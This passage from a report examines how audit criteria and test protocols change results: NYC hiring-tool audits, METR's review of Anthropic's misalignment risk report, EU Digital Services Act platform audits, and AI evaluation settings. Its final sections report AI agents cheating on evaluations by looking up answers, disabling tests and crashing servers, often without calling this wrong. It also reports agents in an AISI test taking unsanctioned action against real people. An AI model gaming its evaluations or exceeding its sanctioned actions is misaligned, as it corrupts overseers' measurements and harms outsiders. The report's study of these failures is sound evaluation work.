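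Both bounds assume that all the unknown applicants belonged to the group, but the lower one assumes that the tool rejected them all and the upper one that it selected them all. If a group has 200 known applicants, 80 of them selected, and there are 50 unknowns, the reported selection rate is 40%, but the actual rate could be anywhere from 32% to 52%. Using the lower bound, 70% of the impact ratios that could be checked might fall below 0.8. The unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group, and if they have the same mix as the known ones, that share drops to 28%.

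So a legal rule can define the metric exactly and still leave auditors enough room to change the result. But a sceptic can fairly reply that the result has no direct consequence under Local Law 144. An employer that reports a ratio of 0.4 has complied as fully as one that reports 0.95. A low ratio may still help someone who sues for discrimination, which may explain why some firms keep bad results private. Wright and colleagues found only nine ratios below 0.8 among the 386 in the published audits they collected. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for audits and declined to post them.

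### Audits without a shared manual

Working manuals can't decide the results of most AI audits if most auditors don't have one, and some evidence suggests that they don't. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) screened 4,259 documents on AI auditing and kept 58 that deal with how the parts of an AI system work with one another, with users and with their surroundings. At most two of the 58 (fewer than 5%) refer to an established standard or certification. The 58 contain more than 28 different approaches and aim to assess 33 different qualities, from accuracy to trust. Fewer than half use the word "auditor".

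This finding comes from a review of one kind of audit, and its searches date from November 2024, before the EU's Code of Practice existed. Nearly two-thirds of the documents propose a method rather than apply an existing one, and people proposing a new method have less reason to cite an old standard. More importantly, a manual doesn't have to be a standard. A research team that writes a protocol for its own audit has a working manual, even if nobody else uses it. It would be more accurate to say that these auditors have dozens of manuals but share hardly any of them.

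Results should vary more when every team writes its own criteria, which supports the manual thesis. But a private protocol has little authority, which weakens the thesis. The pressures that Parrillo found behind agency guidance are mostly missing. No supervisor holds the auditor to the protocol, and the audited company has no reason to learn it, because the next auditor will bring a different one.

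Access also shapes these homemade manuals, because the scope they set can depend on what a company is willing to show. Almost three-quarters of the audits in the review took an internal approach, and Davis and colleagues suggest this may be because insiders hold the data and the permissions. They cite an audit of the hiring platform Pymetrics that covered only one product because the auditors could not get access to others.

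Security specialists seem to agree that the field lacks shared procedures. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research what would do most for AI security. Developing protocols for auditing AI companies ranked seventh for importance, and specifications for top-tier red teaming ranked second for cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells both services and helped design the interviews. Outside reviewers checked the work for bias. The ranking is still better evidence that experts think such manuals are lacking than that new ones would change many results.

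### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Expert judgement can also go further than any written procedure. In a 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) was low as of July. METR assessed this argument in October in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that the conclusion was right, but largely for reasons other than Anthropic's. METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

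A checklist with a box for "risk is low" would have recorded the agreement but not the disagreement about why the risk is low. The reason matters because safeguards may keep the risk low as models improve, while the models' limits are reassuring only as long as they last. METR was also not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk, and few audit templates include a question about this.

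Skill alone may not explain METR's verdict. Anthropic had withheld some examples from the public version of its report, and seeing them led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Equally skilled reviewers with only the public text might have been less critical.

METR got its access because companies agreed to give it. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of a report on sabotage risk from the model Claude Opus 4.6 to review (METR, 2026). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a later pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. An equally skilled team that the companies hadn't invited could not have done either the review or the assessment.

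Relying on judgement also makes disagreements hard to settle. If a second team had read the same unredacted report and found the safeguards convincing, an outsider would have no obvious way to tell which team was right. A shared manual would at least show where the two teams disagreed. METR's review is good evidence that experts can see past a company's argument, but a single review can't show how often experts would agree with one another.

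### What American bills and laws settle themselves

American lawmakers are now deciding how much of this to write into law. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers state and federal bills, executive actions and industry proposals. Some would require independent audits for particular uses of AI. Others would have private assessors, often called independent verification organisations, certify models against set requirements, and still others would have a government body approve models before release. The Center also stresses how hard it is to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend, a problem that none of these arrangements removes.

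New York City's hiring rules specify what auditors must measure but set no limit on the result. Illinois does the opposite, according to the National Law Review (2026). Since January 2026, its Human Rights Act has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has banned discriminatory use, but it does not specify what evidence would prove discrimination. An assessor in Illinois might well fall back on the four-fifths rule, and would then face the same choices about comparators and missing data as auditors in New York, but with liability at stake.

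Three bills in Congress deal mainly with government powers. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a lot would depend on how the evaluators define danger.

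Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Judging by Parrillo's evidence on drugs and car emissions, this requirement would give the regulator's manual more influence over developers than anything in the EU's rules does. If Congress passed the bill, the statute would change the outcome by making the manual more powerful, so it would be hard to separate the effects of the two.

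The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest on access. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, and unlike METR, they would not depend on a company's invitation. The draft would also make developers liable to third parties for unintended actions by their models. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, giving the regulator about that long to work out what its evaluators should look for.

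## How different auditors applied the same European law to platforms

The closest thing to a test of how far manuals decide audit results comes from the EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services. The law places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These duties cover advertising, complaints, the protection of children and the recommender algorithms that choose what users see. Article 37 requires each of these companies to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has met them. Several audit firms therefore apply the same law at the same time, and the platforms have to publish the reports.

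The first 19 reports appeared in late 2024. Three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, wrote 17 of them, as Albert reported in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). X hired FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia hired Holistic AI.

### What the rules leave open

The audit procedure comes from a delegated regulation, a binding text in which the European Commission fills in the details of the statute. The auditor is the organisation the platform "has contracted" to do the audit. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) describes the other rules. For each duty, the auditor must conclude "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and a single negative makes the overall opinion negative. The auditor needs "reasonable assurance", meaning a high but not absolute level of certainty, and must explain any failure to reach it. A firm can't take the job if it sold the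 platform other services in the previous 12 months, and its fee can't depend on the result.

The regulation contains no common definitions or benchmarks for most duties. Auditors set their own criteria using information from the platform, including the "benchmarks used by the audited provider".

For the evidence, most firms relied on ISAE 3000, an international standard for audits of anything other than past financial accounts. According to Zornetta, only the auditors of X and Wikipedia did not. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, list the techniques it prescribes:

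- **Inspection:** reading documents, settings or samples of code.
- **Observation:** watching staff carry out a procedure.
- **Inquiry:** asking people who know, usually managers.
- **Confirmation:** getting corroboration from a third party.
- **Re-performance:** carrying out the procedure again independently.

An auditor checking whether a platform answers complaints promptly could ask the manager in charge, read the written policy, or file some complaints and time the replies. ISAE 3000 allows all three methods, but timing the replies is the most likely to expose a platform whose practice is worse than its policy. The audit criteria must still define how fast a reply has to be to count as prompt.

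Solarova and colleagues add that these techniques come from financial auditing, where a control that works today will usually work tomorrow. A recommender system retrains on new data all the time, so a check on one day is weaker evidence about the rest of the year.

### Facebook's definitions in EY's audit

In its audit of Facebook, EY used some of the platform's own definitions as audit criteria. According to Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, EY copied the wording of the Digital Services Act into the criteria section and added the "Management's definition" where Meta, Facebook's owner, had defined a vague term. EY's contract with Meta stated that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation, and EY's report made Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms.

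Two examples show why Meta's definitions mattered. Article 20(4) requires platforms to handle users' complaints in a "timely" way and to correct mistakes "without undue delay", which Meta defined as 72 hours. Article 23(1) requires them to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Meta's threshold starts at seven infringements in a year, and the penalty is a 24-hour block. Holznagel calls this surprisingly friendly to infringers.

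Suppose a platform settles half of its complaints within 24 hours and 97% within 72 hours, and the auditor tolerates 5% late replies. The platform passes under Meta's definition of a timely reply but fails badly under a 24-hour one. Meta's definition of a frequent offender also excludes a user whom Facebook catches posting illegal content six times in a year, so an auditor who accepts that definition would not report a failure to suspend them.

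Holznagel found no instance in the Facebook audit where EY gave its own interpretation of the Act or explained why any of Meta's definitions fell short. This may have affected the findings on recommender systems. Article 38 requires a feed that does not rely on profiling, and campaign groups had complained that Meta's version was "non-sticky", meaning that a user's choice of it did not last. EY's report didn't mention the problem. Holznagel thinks EY missed it because the firm had never worked out what an effective choice would require. EY may instead have noticed the problem and thought it acceptable. An outsider can't tell which, because the audit criteria only repeat the Act.

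### The auditors' defence

The auditors can reasonably defend relying on platforms' own readings of the law, since a company has to decide what a duty means before it can comply, and an audit firm can't settle that meaning as a court can. *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025) quotes EY's explanation in the Facebook report that many obligations had to be supplemented by the platform's own legal determinations, benchmarks or definitions. The delegated regulation refers to such benchmarks. The large firms can also fairly say that they asked for a shared manual and didn't get one. According to Zornetta, they warned the Commission during its consultation that leaving the criteria to auditors would make reports harder to compare and might undermine auditors' independence.

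Holznagel replies that a platform's benchmarks can set the units of measurement but not determine what the law means. Otherwise the auditor would be checking whether the platform complies with its own reading of the Act. Another part of the regulation supports this. According to Zornetta, an auditor who concludes "positive with comments" may use the comments to remark on the platform's benchmarks, so EY had an obvious place to object to the 72 hours or the seven infringements.

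The firms' other controversial practice is to give no conclusion on duties that the Commission is investigating. EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, including the main ones on systemic risk (large-scale harms to things like elections and public health). It explained that the investigation might produce significant contrary evidence. The European Contact Group, an industry body whose members include EY, Deloitte and KPMG, recommends this approach in many cases. Albert suspects that the underlying worry is legal liability if the Commission later disagrees.

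The stated reason would justify the same omission in any audit, because a regulator might always hold evidence that the auditor hasn't seen, whether or not it has opened an investigation. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that allows the omission, and EY reported that Meta had cooperated fully.

### Different tests for the same duties

Solarova and colleagues compared how auditors assessed the same three duties in four first-round reports, about 180 pages in all: EY's on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG's on TikTok. For each duty on each platform, they recorded the auditor's methods, evidence, interpretation of vague terms and conclusion.

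| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the recommender works | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Checked that the setting existed and was easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence that the settings had worked all year |
| Show minors no ads based on profiling | Reported that YouTube sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figures | Accepted the age that users state | Gave no conclusion on the wider duty to protect minors, because of an investigation |
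| Allow no ad targeting by sensitive data such as health | Found that advertisers could choose only from an approved list | Pointed to contracts that make advertisers responsible for their data | Tested whether the system blocked ads with banned keywords |

EY tested recommender settings more rigorously on YouTube than on Facebook, so methods varied within a single firm as well as between firms. A setting that did nothing would have failed the YouTube test but might have passed the Facebook one.

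Solarova and colleagues also noticed that TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted the limits of its evidence, while YouTube received passing conclusions on claims without supporting figures. If this pattern were general, clients would be better off with an auditor who admitted less. But the evidence for it comes from one platform, and Zornetta counted 11 "partly compliant" conclusions and no "not compliant" ones in the same TikTok report. The researchers could read only the public versions of the reports, which describe what auditors say they did.

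The platforms' definitions of the law's terms varied as much as the auditors' tests. The law requires that users can reach the recommender settings "directly and easily". Chapman found that Snap defined this as tools available to all users, while Pinterest's definition involved a pop-up and one-click access. A setting three menus deep could satisfy Snap's definition but not Pinterest's. X's auditor planned to test the platform's recommender more thoroughly but dropped the tests for lack of resources.

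None of this shows that the verdicts would have changed, and a study of another duty suggests that they often wouldn't have. Annabell's *DSA Audits* compares how auditors of eight social media platforms checked Article 26(2), which requires platforms to let users, including paid influencers, declare that a post is commercial. The only step all the auditors took was to ask management about the process. Five examined how visible the label was, and two checked that it appeared in the languages of EU countries. For LinkedIn, Deloitte sampled a single video. Seven platforms had a built-in disclosure tool, while X expected people to type hashtags such as #ad.

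All eight platforms passed, although their auditors used different manuals. This is more likely because every auditor set a low bar than because the platforms were all clearly compliant. Annabell doubts that they were, having found in earlier research that the tools on several of them were hard to find or see. Only X would have failed a criterion that required a built-in label. FTI recommended that X add one, but X declined, partly because FTI had already given it a positive conclusion.

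### Verdicts by audit firm

If the choice of auditor matters, verdicts should differ between firms. Zornetta counted the conclusions for each platform in the first round, and adding them up by firm gives this:

| Auditor | Platforms | Compliant | Partly compliant | Not compliant | No verdict because of an investigation | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EY | 10 | 583 | 33 | 4 | 28 | 0 |
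| Deloitte | 4 | 169 | 22 | 22 | 0 | 55 |
| KPMG | 3 | 162 | 38 | 4 | 25 | 0 |
| FTI Consulting | 1 | 72 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Holistic AI | 1 | 77 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

EY found full compliance in 94% of its conclusive verdicts, compared with 79% for both Deloitte and KPMG. Deloitte issued 55 of the 57 inconclusive verdicts. KPMG also lacked evidence for part of its TikTok audit but has no inconclusive verdicts in the table, so the firms may have recorded similar gaps in evidence differently.

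The firms' manuals may not explain these differences. Booking.com alone accounts for 17 of Deloitte's 22 negative verdicts and 30 of its inconclusive ones, and Deloitte reported serious gaps in the company's records. EY's ten platforms, including five from Google and two from Meta, belong to only five companies, so they are not ten independent cases. Platforms also choose their auditors. A company that expects trouble might look for a lenient firm and a careful company might pick a strict one, which would hide a real difference between firms.

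The number of negative conclusions depends on who counts them. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that every first-round audit except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions. Zornetta's table lists none for ten of the other platforms. The most likely explanation is that EY often qualifies its verdicts. Meta (2024) reported five "except for" findings across Facebook and Instagram, in which EY concluded that the company had not fully met a requirement. Readers could class these findings as either partial compliance or failure.

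Nearly every auditor found something wrong, whether or not the company had supplied the criteria. The five findings against Meta mostly concerned fairly concrete requirements, such as breaking down its moderation figures by type of violation. A company has much less room to interpret a list of required figures in its own favor than a word like "timely".

### X under two auditors and a regulator

Two firms and the Commission have assessed X, which allows a closer comparison. FTI Consulting (2024) carried out the first audit between March and August 2024. The Commission had opened proceedings against X the previous December, but FTI still gave conclusions on the duties under investigation. It was the only first-round auditor to issue negative conclusions on systemic risk. Albert reports that X told FTI it had a separate assessment of risks from its use of data, but never provided it. X also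 had a policy of leaving borderline posts up while limiting their reach. It had treated this policy only as a safeguard, and FTI thought X should also have examined it as a possible source of risk.

FTI was also more open about its criteria. According to Holznagel, it ran specific readability tests to decide whether X's terms and conditions were in "clear, plain, intelligible" language, and it disclosed the benchmark. Anyone who thinks the benchmark is too strict or too lax can repeat the tests with a different one.

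X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk and hired BDO for the second audit. BDO belongs to the European Contact Group and followed its guidance. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) gives no conclusion on ten provisions under investigation, including the systemic risk duties that X had failed in FTI's audit. The change of auditor thus replaced FTI's negative verdicts on those duties with no conclusion.

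Other failures became passes. FTI had failed X's annual report on content moderation because the report omitted the grounds for users' complaints and the error rates of automated moderation. BDO passed the following year's report. BDO checked that the report gave the grounds for complaints, so X had probably added them. But none of the 11 steps BDO listed mentions error rates, even though the audit criteria, which quote the Act, include them. The pass could mean that X added the error rates or that BDO didn't check for them.

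BDO let X interpret the Act, much as EY did with Meta. Article 14(4) requires platforms to enforce their rules in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with regard to users' fundamental rights. X defined that phrase as "Performed in accordance with X's policies". A platform with a disproportionate policy could therefore pass by following it consistently. BDO assessed this duty only by asking X about it and reading X's published policies, without checking any actual moderation decisions. It used no readability test to assess the clarity of X's terms. BDO headed its conclusion "Positive" but wrote in the next sentence that X "partially complied".

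BDO also admits in its report that different but acceptable choices about benchmarks "can result in materially different measurements". This is probably a stock caveat, but it matches the thesis that working manuals influence audit results.

FTI appears stricter than BDO but more lenient than the European Commission. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching three articles of the Act, including Article 39, which requires a public, searchable archive of advertisements. X argued that FTI had given it a positive conclusion on this article. The Commission rejected the argument in its decision because an audit does not bind it.

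It also used FTI's notes against X. The auditors had been unable to access the archive through the software interface that Article 39 requires, and had written that the search results were "overly challenging for the average user". A strict reader of the article could have failed X for the missing interface alone.

The Commission went further than FTI in testing the archive. X made users wait 200 seconds for a report, but Commission staff were able to get one in 15 seconds without errors. The Commission also relied on a researcher's comparison of the archive with ads that 151 users in France had seen. The archive contained only 52% of the ads in one sample and 58% in another. FTI had also judged X compliant on researchers' access to data, and the Commission found a breach there too.

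FTI and the Commission examined X under the same articles over roughly the same period and reached opposite conclusions. This is the best evidence in the set of audits that an assessor's tests and reading of the law can reverse a result. But the two differed in more than their manuals. The Commission could demand documents, had no fee from X to lose, and had two years to investigate.

The case also supports the sceptics' view that legal power matters more than manuals. X could ignore FTI's negative findings and replace the firm, but after the fine it committed to improving the archive and researchers' access. The European Commission will receive the results of another independent audit of the changes.

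### The second year

The second round, published in late 2025, covered 23 platforms. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that positive conclusions on individual duties rose from 72% to 79%, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. For recommender systems, negative conclusions fell to zero from between 13% and 25% in the first round, depending on the duty. KPMG itself audits platforms under the Act, so it has some interest in reporting steady progress.

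Platforms may well have improved. They may also have learned what their auditors wanted to see, and the auditors may have softened their criteria. The second round also included four new platforms. The auditors seem unlikely to have softened their criteria generally, because some results got worse. The share of negative conclusions on Article 16(5), which requires platforms to tell people promptly what they decided about reported content, rose from 15% to 43%.

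Wikipedia's results are a reason not to read too much into differences between audit firms. In KPMG's count, Wikipedia was the only platform without a negative conclusion in the first year and had the highest share of them in the second. According to Albert, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors, so the same firm audited Wikipedia both times. Part of the increase may come from KPMG's counting method, because Wikipedia's auditor gave one verdict per article and KPMG applied it to every duty within that article. Still, if one auditor's verdicts on one platform can change this much in a year, the first-year differences between firms could easily have arisen even if they all used the same criteria.

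In the second year of audits, BDO gave X a negative overall opinion because investigations had kept the firm from assessing ten provisions. EY faced the same obstacle at Facebook and Instagram but gave no overall opinion. Neither firm had examined the conduct in question, so only their reporting practices can explain the difference. BDO's opinion also seems inconsistent with the delegated regulation, which allows a negative overall opinion only if the auditor reached at least one negative conclusion. KPMG counted no negative conclusions in BDO's audit of X.

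### What a cleaner comparison would need

Measuring the effect of the manual would require two audit teams, using different manuals, to assess the same platform over the same period with the same access and evidence. The Commission would have to choose the teams, or they would have to be picked at random, because a platform's own choice may depend on the result it expects. Even then, the verdicts might differ because of the teams' skill rather than their criteria.

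The way to separate the manual's effect from the assessors' is to have each team judge some duties by the platform's definitions and others by an outside body's, then swap the duties between teams. The manual is responsible if verdicts change with the definitions whichever team applies them, and the assessors are responsible if verdicts change with the team. Including duties such as Article 39, where the Commission has run its own tests, would help because two auditors can agree and both be wrong.

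An easier test is already available. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors under Article 28(1), whose wording stayed the same. The guidelines are not binding, but according to Compact they do not accept users' self-declared age as sufficient on its own and should influence audits for 2025–26. Comparing verdicts from before and after the guidelines would keep the law constant while the criteria changed. However, platforms will have changed their age checks in response, so differences in the verdicts could also reflect those changes. Auditors could avoid this problem by rejudging their 2024 evidence under the 2025 guidelines.

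## How test settings, grading rules and red-team instructions change a result

Evaluators of AI models often give a model the same tasks twice, raise one limit in between and compare the scores. This makes the effect of a protocol much easier to measure than the effect of audit criteria. Nobody seems to have had two audit firms check the same platform with only the criteria changed, but several teams published measurements of protocol effects in 2025 and 2026.

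### Choosing the items and tuning the prompts

The July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic grading, and it follows the order of their work. It does not cover red teaming, the interpretation of results, or agents, which are models that use tools and work through many steps on their own. Many of the guide's practices also apply to agents, but leaving them out is a large gap because tests of hacking ability mostly use agents.

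An evaluator first defines the ability to be tested, then looks for a suitable benchmark, a ready-made set of test items. Some benchmarks are too easy to separate the best models, and others have leaked into training data, which inflates scores. Luck also affects scores more when there are fewer items. If a model has an even chance of getting each of 100 items right, luck can easily move its score by ten points in either direction, and cutting that margin to five points takes 400 items.

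The Network wants grading to be identical for every model, but it accepts different prompts when the aim is to find out what each model can do. Settings that are easy to overlook can also change the result. Letting a model reason for longer before it answers generally improves its score, especially in advanced mathematics. Nominally the same model can also have different capabilities on two cloud providers, for instance because one has compressed the weights.

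Most adjustments to test settings are forms of elicitation, which means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes its method in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Its testers may prompt a model to break a task into steps, give it a command line, generate several answers and keep the best one, or set up copies of the model to criticise one another. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would, so a test that skips them understates what the model can do.

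AISI also uses elicitation to imitate particular attackers, who differ in skill, expertise and computing power. The effort put into a test therefore depends on which attacker the testers choose to imitate, and the EU's Code of Practice leaves that choice largely to the developer.

Tuning a prompt can introduce an error of its own. To avoid it, the Network recommends splitting the items into three sets that don't overlap:

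- **Exploratory set:** two to five items that testers try out by hand.
- **Tuning set:** typically 70–80% of the items, for comparing prompts and settings.
- **Evaluation set:** typically 20–30% of the items. Testers don't look at these until they have finished tuning, and only these count towards the reported score.

Suppose testers try 20 prompts on the same 100 items and report the best score, without holding out separate items for the final score. If the model's true success rate is 40% with every prompt, the scores will still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.4 × 0.6/100), or 4.9 points. The highest of 20 independent scores is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the testers can expect to report about 49%. On fresh items, the winning prompt would score about 40%. The real inflation would usually be smaller, because the same items tend to be hard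 under every prompt, but the Network counts choosing and scoring a prompt on the same items among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

The split makes the final score less precise. If only 25 of the 100 items are left for the final test, the margin of error grows to about 19 points either way. A tester with a small benchmark has to choose between a biased score and an imprecise one. The Network offers its percentages only as a starting point and notes that the absolute number of items usually matters more.

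### Attempts, token budgets and safeguards

The made-up model with a one-in-five chance of solving each task shows how much the number of attempts can matter. If p is the chance of success on one attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The model scores about 67% with five attempts and about 89% with ten. If the danger threshold is 50%, the model falls just below it with three attempts (49%) and above it with four (59%), so allowing one more attempt in the protocol reverses the verdict.

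This calculation assumes that every task is equally hard for the model. Suppose the model always solves 10% of the tasks, solves another 20% half the time and can't solve the remaining 70%. Its average on one attempt is still 20%, but if any of ten attempts counts, it scores only about 30%. It will never reach 50%, because more attempts don't help with the tasks it can't solve.

Measured gains are smaller than the first calculation suggests. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) let six models submit up to 999 answers within a single run and counted a task as solved if any answer was right. Compared with counting only the first answer, this added 6 points on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and 17 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Because the answers came from the same run, they weren't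 independent attempts.

On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers raised the score by 25 points when the software showed the model whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when it didn't. Such feedback is realistic for a break-in but not for medical advice, where nobody tells the model that its first answer was wrong.

#### Token budgets

A token budget limits how many tokens (fragments of text, often shorter than a word) a model may read and write before testers stop it. Low budgets keep tests cheap, and until recently they made results only slightly less accurate, because most models got stuck early.

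AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests in which AISI and the security firm Irregular gave models much higher limits than usual on hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. The models, all released by the end of November 2025, solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more than older ones. An average run at AISI's limit cost about $10, so five runs on each of 70 tasks would cost about $3,500 per model.

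AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of points. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. At a steady gain per doubling, this model would cross a 20% threshold at about 14 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would report that it was below the threshold.

Low token budgets especially understate what models can do on the longest tasks, because those need the most tokens. AISI estimates the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete 80% of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised this estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14 for the best models. A simulated attack on a corporate network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested could complete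 it with less than 30 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on two simulated networks and found that performance rose with the budget without levelling off.

Other subjects are less sensitive. McFadyen and colleagues compared usual budgets with much larger ones for the same six models:

| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Larger budget in tokens | Average gain in points |
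|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. Scores on the software benchmarks barely changed because their usual token budgets are already large. When AISI started from 1 million tokens, a tenfold increase improved results on the software benchmarks by about 25%. HealthBench scores also barely changed, even though its usual budget is tiny. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running its code.

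#### Safeguards

Testers also have to decide whether to leave a model's safeguards on. The Network asks them to document the choice and justify it by the test's purpose. A test with safeguards on measures what an ordinary user could get from the model, while a test without them comes closer to measuring what someone could get after defeating the safeguards. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received both the final model and a "railfree" version.

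Permissive test settings also carry risks. AISI tests models with some safety filters off and with access to the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that in July 2026, agents in one of its routine hacking tests took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Evaluators may respond by cutting off internet access, which would make tests safer but less like the conditions real attackers work in.

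### Cheating and faulty graders

Even when every setting is fixed, the score depends on which successes the testers accept. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the testers built it, in a way that undermines the measurement. They wrote for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates models, and used an AI tool to search CAISI's old test records.

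Some models looked up the answers to hacking challenges online. Others switched off the checks meant to test their code, or crashed a server when the task was to exploit a particular weakness in it. Crashing the server accounted for 4.8% of the records on one hacking benchmark. On two other benchmarks, each type of successful cheating affected between 0.1% and 0.3% of records. These figures are lower bounds because the search may have missed cases.

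NIST, CAISI's parent agency, says that the evaluator's intention is what matters for the score, even if the model broke no explicit rule, and that loopholes disadvantage models that stick to the spirit of the task. It also cites a larger effect from the testing company Scale AI, which found that scores fell by about 15% when it blocked access to a website that hosted many benchmark answers.

Models try to cheat far more often than they succeed. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked tried to cheat in hacking tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1% of cases. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. AISI therefore reads test records by hand before it publishes a result, and believes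 that no undetected cheating has inflated its published scores.

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much can depend on the rule for cheating. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains the design. METR set the model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, then estimated the length of task it would complete half the time. METR calculated this in three ways:

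| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the runs with cheating left no data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. Transformer reports that the standard rule put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while counting cheating as success would have put it far ahead.

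METR's conclusion about risk didn't depend on the choice. METR relied on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities when it judged that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

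Grading errors can raise a model's score even when the model does nothing to exploit them. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) wrote a checklist for agent benchmarks and applied it to ten popular ones. Seven had tasks that agents could pass without the ability being tested, or fail despite having it. Graders in seven of the ten could mark a failure as a success or the reverse. They also revised an eleventh benchmark, CVE-Bench, as a case study.

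| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline customer service) | An agent that does nothing passes the tasks designed to be impossible | Up to 38 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer (software jobs) | Agents can tamper with the tests | Up to 100% with nothing solved |
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | The grader looks for a certain command, even if it never ran | 32.5 points too high |
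| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | The tests leave out many kinds of input | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena (using websites) | The grader accepts irrelevant text and some empty answers | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld (browser tasks) | Websites have changed since the designers wrote the tests | 28 points too low |

On the airline tasks, the agent that did nothing beat one built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. But some of these figures are worst cases. A real agent may handle the impossible tasks properly and deserve its points, and an agent that can touch the tests gains nothing if it never does. The figures also date from July 2025, so the designers may have fixed some of the faults since. The OSWorld result shows that errors can lower scores as well as raise them, so an evaluator can't correct for them by assuming every score is too high.

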